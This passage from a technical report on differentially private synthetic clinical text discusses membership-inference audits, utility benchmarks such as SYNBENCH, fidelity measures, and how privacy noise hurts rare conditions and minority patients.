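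The attack's AUCs on PsyTAR, 0.39 at ε = 4 and 0.58 at ε = 0.5, are consistent with guessing. With 50 members and 50 non-members, guessing gives an AUC between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 percent of tests. The difference between the two AUCs is therefore not good evidence that stricter privacy made the attack easier. Sun and colleagues also suggest that some of the variation is due to sampling.

The definition of neighbouring datasets could also explain part of the gap. *SYNBENCH* describes them as differing by a single record but does not specify whether the record is added or replaced. If the 100 datasets were all the same size, the targets replaced other records, and the limit for ε = 1 should apply at ε = 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, this raises the limit on the true-positive rate from 16 to 27 percent.

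A fault in the privacy accounting would also produce curves above the limit, and these results can't rule one out. It would take many more releases to tell which explanation is correct. For the hospital, this means comparing the lower confidence bound with the stated ε rather than the raw curve with the limit.

### What the attacks add to an overlap audit

Meeus and colleagues checked how much of each canary appeared word for word in the synthetic film reviews by counting how many of its runs of words occurred anywhere in the release. Each canary had 50 words, 30 ordinary and 20 strange.

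| Length of run | Runs from a planted canary found in the release | Runs from a canary left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A ten-word rule would have flagged almost nothing in this release, and it would have flagged planted and unplanted canaries about equally. The attack still distinguished planted from unplanted canaries with an AUC of 0.76, using small differences in how often common word pairs occurred. Nobody would notice these differences by reading the notes.

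A release from the HIV clinic could therefore pass an overlap audit perfectly and still expose patients. For a general hospital, where membership is less sensitive, a membership attack is mainly useful for checking the software, because the hospital can compare the number it produces with the stated ε.

The overlap audit is still better for finding a leak that someone must remove. It covers every note and shows the copied passage and the patient it came from, while a membership score indicates only that a record has probably left a trace. The matching method of Amin and colleagues has some advantages of both, since every match is a passage that someone can read, and the held-back notes show how many matches to expect by chance.

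### Why a failed attack does not prove privacy

If an attack finds nothing, the lower bound on ε is zero, and the true ε could be any number above that. Amin and colleagues say the same of their own tests, which can disprove a claim of privacy but never confirm one. They add that a failed test is still informative if it looks for the kinds of disclosure the auditor is worried about and finds few actual cases.

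Current attacks on synthetic text are too weak to check most stated budgets. In the subgroup audit's best result, the attack identified 61 percent of members at a false-positive rate of up to 5 percent. At 5 percent, that converts to an ε of about 2.5 before any allowance for chance, even though the generator had no differential privacy. If the hospital ran the same attack on a release with a stated ε of 3 and found nothing wrong, it still could not tell whether the noise had been added.

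A weak result may also be due to the attacker's method. If the hospital had audited the Enron emails by counting word pairs, it would have missed much of the leakage that the attack model detected.

A few patients can also be badly exposed even when the AUC is near 0.5. If a release fully exposes 10 of 1,000 members and reveals nothing about the other 990, the AUC is only 0.505, but guessing alone can give up to about 0.525 with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

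If the hospital fine-tuned its own generator, it can run a much more demanding test by attacking that model directly. Ponomareva and colleagues note that verifying a model's privacy also covers the data generated from it. The attacks that Meeus and colleagues ran on their models without differential privacy had AUCs of 0.89 or more, so they are far better able to reveal an error. If such an attack flagged 990 of 1,000 planted canaries and 5 of 1,000 that were not planted, the lower bound on ε would be 4.4, enough to disprove a stated ε of 3. The hospital can run this test on its own machines, even if it never lets anyone else query the model.

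## Measuring the loss of utility

A release can keep within its privacy budget, withstand every attack and still be useless to researchers. Evaluators usually test its usefulness by training a classifier on the synthetic notes and measuring how well it does on real ones.

### Placing a score between two baselines

Suppose researchers want the synthetic notes to train software that assigns diagnosis codes. The hospital sets aside 10,000 real notes that the generator never sees, and uses them to score:

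1. a trivial rule, such as giving every note the most common code
2. a classifier trained on notes that a public model wrote without private data
3. a classifier trained on synthetic notes from the hospital's own method, run without differential privacy
4. a classifier trained on the release
5. a classifier trained on the real notes

The trivial rule and the classifier trained on real notes mark the ends of the scale, and any other score falls somewhere along it:

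share of the gap recovered = (score − trivial score) ÷ (real-data score − trivial score)

The drop in performance from real notes to synthetic notes made without differential privacy is due to synthesis, and the further drop to the release is due to privacy. If the release does no better than the public model's notes, the private notes added no measurable benefit on this task.

In *SYNBENCH*, Sun and colleagues measured everything on this list except the public model's notes. They report micro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that pools the correct, wrong and missed labels of all categories. The table gives their results for the BERT-base classifier on PsyTAR, the patients' comments on psychiatric drugs. Always choosing the most common label scores 41.8 and training on real comments scores 78.6, a gap of 36.8 points.

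| Method | Score without DP | Score at ε = 4 | Score at ε = 1 | Gap recovered without DP | Gap recovered at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 66.8 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 68% | −4% |
| Aug-PE (private evolution) | 63.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 58% | 41% |
| Diffusion model | 63.6 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 59% | −45% |
| EPSVec (steering with a noisy vector) | 42.7 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 2% | 7% |

With fine-tuning, synthesis lowered the score by 11.8 points and privacy noise lowered it by another 26.3, so at ε = 4 fine-tuning did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the text. With Aug-PE, synthesis lowered the score by 15.5 points, but privacy noise lowered it by only another 6.3.

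These results would look much better without the trivial score for comparison. The fine-tuned model's score of 40.5 is 52 percent of the real-data score, which could be mistaken for half the usefulness of real data. On AsyLax, a set of refugee cases, the trivial rule alone reaches 78 percent of the real-data score.

The test uses private notes, so its results need protection too. For a classifier trained on the release, changing one patient's note among the 10,000 test notes changes the number of correct answers by at most 1. The hospital can therefore publish that accuracy at ε = 0.1 with noise of about 0.1 percentage points. The score of a classifier trained on the real notes is harder to publish, because one training note could change the classifier and many of its answers. The hospital should keep that score private, along with the synthetic notes made without differential privacy. If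 it generates several releases and publishes the one with the best score, that choice also depends on the test patients' notes.

### Nine datasets and four methods

Sun and colleagues ran the same four methods on nine datasets from medicine, finance and law, mostly with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained three classifiers on each synthetic dataset. The table shows the share of the gap that the best method recovered, using the first classifier they list for each dataset.

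| Dataset | Records | Average tokens | Best without DP | Best at ε = 4 | Best method at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research sentences (HoC) | 10,301 | 37 | 62% | 22% | EPSVec |
| Discharge summaries (N2C2'08) | 620 | 1,985 | 53% | 34% | Diffusion model |
| Comments on drugs (PsyTAR) | 5,102 | 19 | 68% | 41% | Aug-PE |
| Discharge summaries (MIMIC) | 4,971 | 2,726 | 76% | 52% | Aug-PE |
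| Financial news (DMSAFN) | 3,876 | 30 | 74% | 76% | EPSVec |
| Financial news (LC37FND) | 5,620 | 836 | 74% | 24% | Fine-tuning |
| Financial tweets (ZsTFNS) | 9,543 | 25 | 90% | 23% | Fine-tuning |
| Refugee cases (AsyLax) | 7,999 | 2,326 | 49% | −3% | Aug-PE |
| EU laws (EurLex) | 4,942 | 266 | 66% | 39% | Aug-PE |

No method scores best in every case, and the last column overstates how well they all perform because the best method is chosen after the scores are known. The hospital would have to choose one method beforehand, and a wrong choice can greatly reduce utility. On the refugee cases, EPSVec scored 25.2 at ε = 4, about half the trivial rule's score.

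A looser privacy budget often brought no gain. On the MIMIC discharge summaries, the classifier BioClinicalBERT scored 64.3, 63.5 and 62.8 when trained on synthetic notes from models fine-tuned at ε = 1, 2 and 4. When trained on Aug-PE's notes, it scored 66.0 at ε = 4 and 60.6 with no noise. Sun and colleagues think the main reason is that the methods don't use the extra budget.

Chance probably accounts for some of it as well. Sun and colleagues' confidence intervals cover repeated training of the classifier on one fixed synthetic dataset, so they leave out variation between runs of the generator. On the DMSAFN financial news, EPSVec scored 70.4 at ε = 4, against 51.4 for the same method without noise. Noise adds no information about the news, so a 19-point advantage for the noisy version is a reason to distrust both figures. Sun and colleagues also chose the strength of the steering separately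 for each dataset and ε, using a classifier trained on the real texts. They say that their privacy accounting doesn't cover this choice, which the hospital would have to count against its privacy budget.

In an earlier, smaller benchmark, *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (Sun, Zahid and colleagues, 2025), the same team tested fine-tuning and Aug-PE on five of these datasets and found a similar pattern. Averaged over datasets and classifiers, scores stayed at about half of the real-data score at every ε from 0.5 to 4. The expected decline at lower ε appeared only when the team kept the best classifier for each dataset. Aug-PE then recovered 28 percent of the gap without privacy, and 26, 23, 21 and 15 percent as ε fell from 4 to 0.5.

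The measured utility depends heavily on the choice of classifier. On the DMSAFN news at ε = 4, text from a fine-tuned model had an average score of 47.5 over three classifiers and 70.1 with the best of them. A hospital that tried only one classifier could therefore report a very different score depending on which it chose.

Larger generators improved scores without privacy noise, but did not reliably do so when noise was added. When Sun and colleagues increased the generator from one billion to eight billion parameters on the 620 discharge summaries, the average score rose from 58.2 to 74.8 without noise and from 67.8 to 69.0 at ε = 4. On the refugee cases at ε = 4, it fell from 46.8 to 29.6. Tan and colleagues had found that the larger GPT-2 did much better on medical abstracts even at ε = 1, but they had 75,316 abstracts.

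### Fidelity and usefulness can diverge

Fidelity is how closely the distribution of the released text matches that of the real text. Sun and colleagues measured it with MAUVE, on which two samples of real text from the same dataset score between 0.86 and 0.99. Without privacy noise, text from fine-tuned models scored 0.96 on the MIMIC summaries. With noise, its score fell close to zero on most datasets. The other three methods never scored above 0.08, with or without noise.

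On PsyTAR at ε = 4, fine-tuned text had a MAUVE of 0.42 and Aug-PE's text 0.02, yet Aug-PE's text was far better for training a classifier. Examples from the 2025 benchmark, generated at ε = 0.5, suggest why. A real comment labelled as describing a side effect reads "Almost no libido at all, Utterly useless." The fine-tuned model wrote "I have had a few side effects." Aug-PE produced a sentence listing blurry vision, dry mouth, dizziness and other complaints. The fine-tuned comment reads like a patient's but names no side effect that a classifier could learn to recognise. Aug-PE's reads like a leaflet, but it names specific side effects because the public model behind it can already describe them.

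A hospital has to decide what its synthetic discharge notes are for. Researchers designing a screen to display the notes need them to look real, while those training a classifier need each note to have content that matches its label.

MAUVE scores from different papers are not comparable. For private evolution at ε = 1, Pang and colleagues measured 0.64 to 0.73, while *SYNBENCH* reports 0.01 or 0.02 on different datasets and with a different setup. The ranking of methods within one paper is informative, but the hospital can't use a score of 0.7 from another paper as a target.

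### Shorter and plainer text

Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, studied the quality of the generated text itself. They fine-tuned five models of up to 14 billion weights on three datasets: interviews with relatives about how someone died, posts from mental health forums, and book summaries. The table gives the range of results across the three models they discuss in detail.

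| Average length in tokens | Real texts | Synthetic, without DP | Synthetic, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews about deaths | 180 | 184–203 | 31–105 |
| Forum posts | 142 | 144–153 | 62–84 |
| Book summaries | 495 | 410–516 | 164–196 |

Without noise, the models wrote texts of about the right length, so nearly all of the shortening comes from the privacy noise. With noise, the texts were 43 to 83 percent shorter. Çano and Habernal report this loss as 77 to 494 percent because they divide the expected length by the actual length and subtract one. A 300-word discharge note shortened this much would have 50 to 170 words left, and at 50 words it would hardly have room for the medicines and the follow-up plan.

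The grammar score is one minus the number of errors per token, as counted by an automatic checker. At ε = 1 it fell by 8 to 40 percent. Real book summaries score only 0.26 and real interviews 0.69, so the score is useful mainly for comparisons within a collection. Variety, measured as the share of word pairs that are distinct, fell by 9 to 29 percent. Shorter texts normally score higher on that measure, so the true loss of variety is probably larger.

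These results may exaggerate the harm because the batches held only 8 or 16 texts. Such small batches put far more noise on each update than batches of thousands would, as was also the case in the tests of DPRefine.

In classification tests, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. Classifiers trained on the synthetic interviews had to pick one of 44 causes of death. At ε = 1 they were 84 to 87 percent accurate, against 89 percent with real interviews, even though one model's interviews averaged 31 tokens. More than 95 percent of the interviews name the cause outright, so a very short text is enough. The loss was much larger when classifiers had to assign one of 227 genres to a book summary. Accuracy was 47 percent with real summaries, 31 to 40 percent with synthetic ones made without noise, and 9 or 10 percent at ε = 1.

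If most discharge notes state the diagnosis in the first line, almost any release will score well on a test based on diagnosis codes. Predicting which patients will be readmitted depends on details scattered through the note, so the hospital should test that as well.

### Text that the generator already knew

The privacy guarantee does not cover pretraining data, which can also make a method look better than it is. Sun and colleagues searched RedPajama, a public collection of web text similar to what Llama models learn from, for exact copies of the texts in each dataset. They ranked the datasets by this overlap and by the best MAUVE score that any generator reached under differential privacy. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement).

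That is weak evidence about the cause because there are so few datasets. A tweet or one-line comment is more likely than a 2,000-token legal decision to have an exact copy on the web, and is also easier to imitate.

They therefore ran a controlled test with OLMo-2, a model whose pretraining data is public. The private texts were sentences from cancer research, about half of which were in that pretraining data. They built private datasets of 4,000 sentences in which the share of already-seen sentences ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and fine-tuned a separate generator on each at ε = 4. They ran the whole series three times, for 303 generators in all. Classifiers trained on the generators' output were scored on a scale where random guessing is 0 and training on the real sentences is 100. They scored between 39 and 44 when OLMo-2 had seen none of the sentences in pretraining, and between 43 and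 45 when it had seen all of them. The gain was 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the classifier and on how repeated runs were combined.

Familiar text was easier for the generator in all three series, but the effect was small beside the losses from privacy noise. A hospital can't infer from this that a generator would do nearly as well on a kind of document that was rare in its training data. OLMo-2 had almost certainly been trained on a great deal of other cancer research, so even the sentences it had never seen were in a familiar style.

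### Why other studies report small losses

Several studies found much smaller losses than *SYNBENCH*. Yue and colleagues reported a loss of only 2 to 4 percentage points on Yelp reviews at ε = 4. Ochs and Habernal describe a 2022 study by Mattern and colleagues that found no significant loss on public reviews. In October 2026, Pang and colleagues reported a next-word accuracy of 32.7 percent on medical abstracts at ε = 1, against 34.6 percent for a model trained on real abstracts. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the data and in the comparison.

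Dataset size is probably the largest factor for fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues had 1.9 million Yelp reviews, while the largest dataset in *SYNBENCH* has 10,301 records. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend private fine-tuning only above 10,000 records, and eight of the nine *SYNBENCH* datasets are smaller than that. In Tan and colleagues' table of noise multipliers, a dataset of 8,396 records needs about 40 times as much noise as the Yelp reviews at ε = 4. A hospital with 100,000 notes should get better results than the benchmark suggests, though not as good as those on Yelp.

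Reviews are also an easy subject, because a public model has been trained on millions of them and can already imitate a one-star review. In Xie and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on text that GPT-3.5 generated without private data came within about six points of those trained on text from a privately fine-tuned model at predicting star ratings.

Ochs and Habernal repeated the approach on four datasets that their language models could not have seen in pretraining, with 1,000 synthetic texts for each. The results depended heavily on the model. A classifier trained on spam and ordinary emails written by Phi-1.5 was 85 percent accurate at ε = 8 and 80 percent without privacy. With BLOOM's emails, accuracy fell from 94 percent without privacy to 49 percent at ε = 8, no better than guessing. On app reviews and drug reviews, nearly every classifier scored close to the 20 percent expected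 from guessing among five classes. Most of them scored that low without privacy noise too, so the noise-free runs were needed to show that differential privacy wasn't the cause.

The privacy unit also affects the comparison. Ochs and Habernal found 54 people who had written more than one review in the book review data that Mattern and colleagues used. Protecting each person instead of each review would have meant discarding text or adding noise. In the earlier hospital example, allowing two notes per patient instead of one doubled the noise.

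The choice of baseline can completely change how useful a release looks. Pang and colleagues' release scored 32.7 percent, only 1.9 points below the real data. But GPT-3.5's text scored 31.9 percent on the same task with no access to private abstracts, and from that baseline the release recovered only 29 percent of the gap to the real-data score. From the 22.2 percent that private evolution reached with Pang and colleagues' own generator, it recovered 85 percent. The 85 percent figure shows that their method makes much better use of a given generator, but the 29 percent figure is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to use its patients' notes at all.

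Their results are less impressive on a dataset they made from reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions, which appeared after all of their models were released. The task was to predict which of five ratings a reviewer gave, scored by macro-F1, which gives each rating equal weight. Their method scored 25 and 29 percent with two generators. Private evolution scored about 13 percent, the same as a classifier that always predicted one rating would score if half of the reviews had that rating. As in *SYNBENCH*, a looser privacy budget didn't help. Accuracy on the medical abstracts was 32.7 percent at ε = 1 and ε = 2, and 32.5 percent at ε = 4.

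On medical abstracts at ε = 1, Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, DP-RFT, closed only about a third of the gap between Aug-PE's score and that of direct private training. They nevertheless describe it as closing the gap between Aug-PE and private fine-tuning.

A faulty baseline can also make a new method look better than it is. Sun and colleagues found that Aug-PE's published code returned distances of zero for most texts when it ran the search on a GPU with one common embedding model. When most distances are equal, the votes mean very little. Anyone who compares a method with Aug-PE should check for this error.

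### Who bears the loss

An average score can hide a complete failure on rare conditions. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test notes concern rare conditions, and a classifier trained on real notes is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of note. A classifier trained on the release is equally accurate on the 9,000 ordinary notes but gets all 1,000 rare ones wrong, so its overall accuracy is 72 percent. If the trivial rule scores 20 percent, the release recovers 87 percent of the gap between that rule and the classifier trained on real notes, even though software built on the release would misclassify every patient with a rare condition.

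Micro-F1 has the same weakness because it pools all the labels, so common ones dominate. Macro-F1 weights each label equally and would expose the problem, provided the test set has enough examples of the rare ones.

Clipping, training noise and noisy votes all reduce utility more for rare records, and a subject as uncommon as the Van Gogh reviews can disappear. Preparing the data can also do harm before the software adds any noise. To run EPSVec, Sun and colleagues put every combination of labels that occurred only once into a single class called "other". The 620 discharge summaries have 16 possible labels, mostly in combinations too rare to generate separately, so the team generated notes only for combinations of the three most common: hypertension, diabetes and coronary artery disease. They then assigned the other 13 labels by shuffling the real sets of labels among notes of the same combination.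 A synthetic note labelled with one of those 13 conditions therefore contains no information about what the condition looks like in a note.

Privacy makes part of this loss unavoidable. If only one patient had a disease, an accurate description of the case would expose that patient, which the guarantee exists to prevent. If 100 patients had it, the hospital could publish the number of cases to within a few patients at ε = 1, and group privacy would put almost no limit on what the release could reveal about all 100 together. When a topic of that size disappears from the synthetic text, the generator is the cause, and a better one might keep it.

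The hospital can look for such gaps with little additional privacy loss. If each patient counts towards one main diagnosis, it can publish noisy counts for all diagnoses at a total ε of 0.5 and compare them with the synthetic notes. If the release has 5 notes on a condition and the noisy count is 100, the hospital can generate more. It should warn users that the extra notes may mostly reflect general information about the condition from the public model.

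Publishing accuracy for each condition is harder. Noise that moves a score on 10,000 notes by 0.1 points would move a score on 20 notes by 50 points, so the hospital would have to combine rare conditions into broader groups.

The loss of utility can also fall more heavily on some groups of people. Çano and Habernal cite two studies from 2024 in which language models tuned with differential privacy became more biased, in one case because the tuning made it harder to tell positive from negative examples of protected groups. If most of a hospital's patients speak English at home, notes that mention an interpreter are rare, like notes about a rare disease, and software trained on the released text may work worst for patients who need an interpreter.

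### Generating more and keeping the best

The hospital can try to recover some of the lost quality by generating more notes than it needs and discarding the poor ones with a filter that has no access to the private notes.

Sun and colleagues asked a language model whether each synthetic text resembled the kind they wanted, such as a social media post about a drug's side effects. They scored each text by the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" and kept the high-scoring texts. The table gives the change in MAUVE for fine-tuned text.

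| Dataset | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on drugs (PsyTAR) | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Financial news (DMSAFN) | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The filter made the comments on drugs worse at three of the four privacy budgets, and its largest gain is tiny compared with the gap between fine-tuned text and real text, though they call the result promising. Filters do better at repairing language, as in DPRefine.

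A filter can only choose among the notes that the generator wrote, so it can't recover what the noise removed from the model. It may even add to the loss for rare conditions, because a judge that favors typical discharge notes will first reject unusual ones, such as a true account of an organ tuner's fall. The hospital can limit this by filtering each diagnosis separately and keeping the same share of notes from each. It can also use the judge to check for particular faults, such as impossible doses, missing sections or notes that break off, instead of whether the note looks typical.
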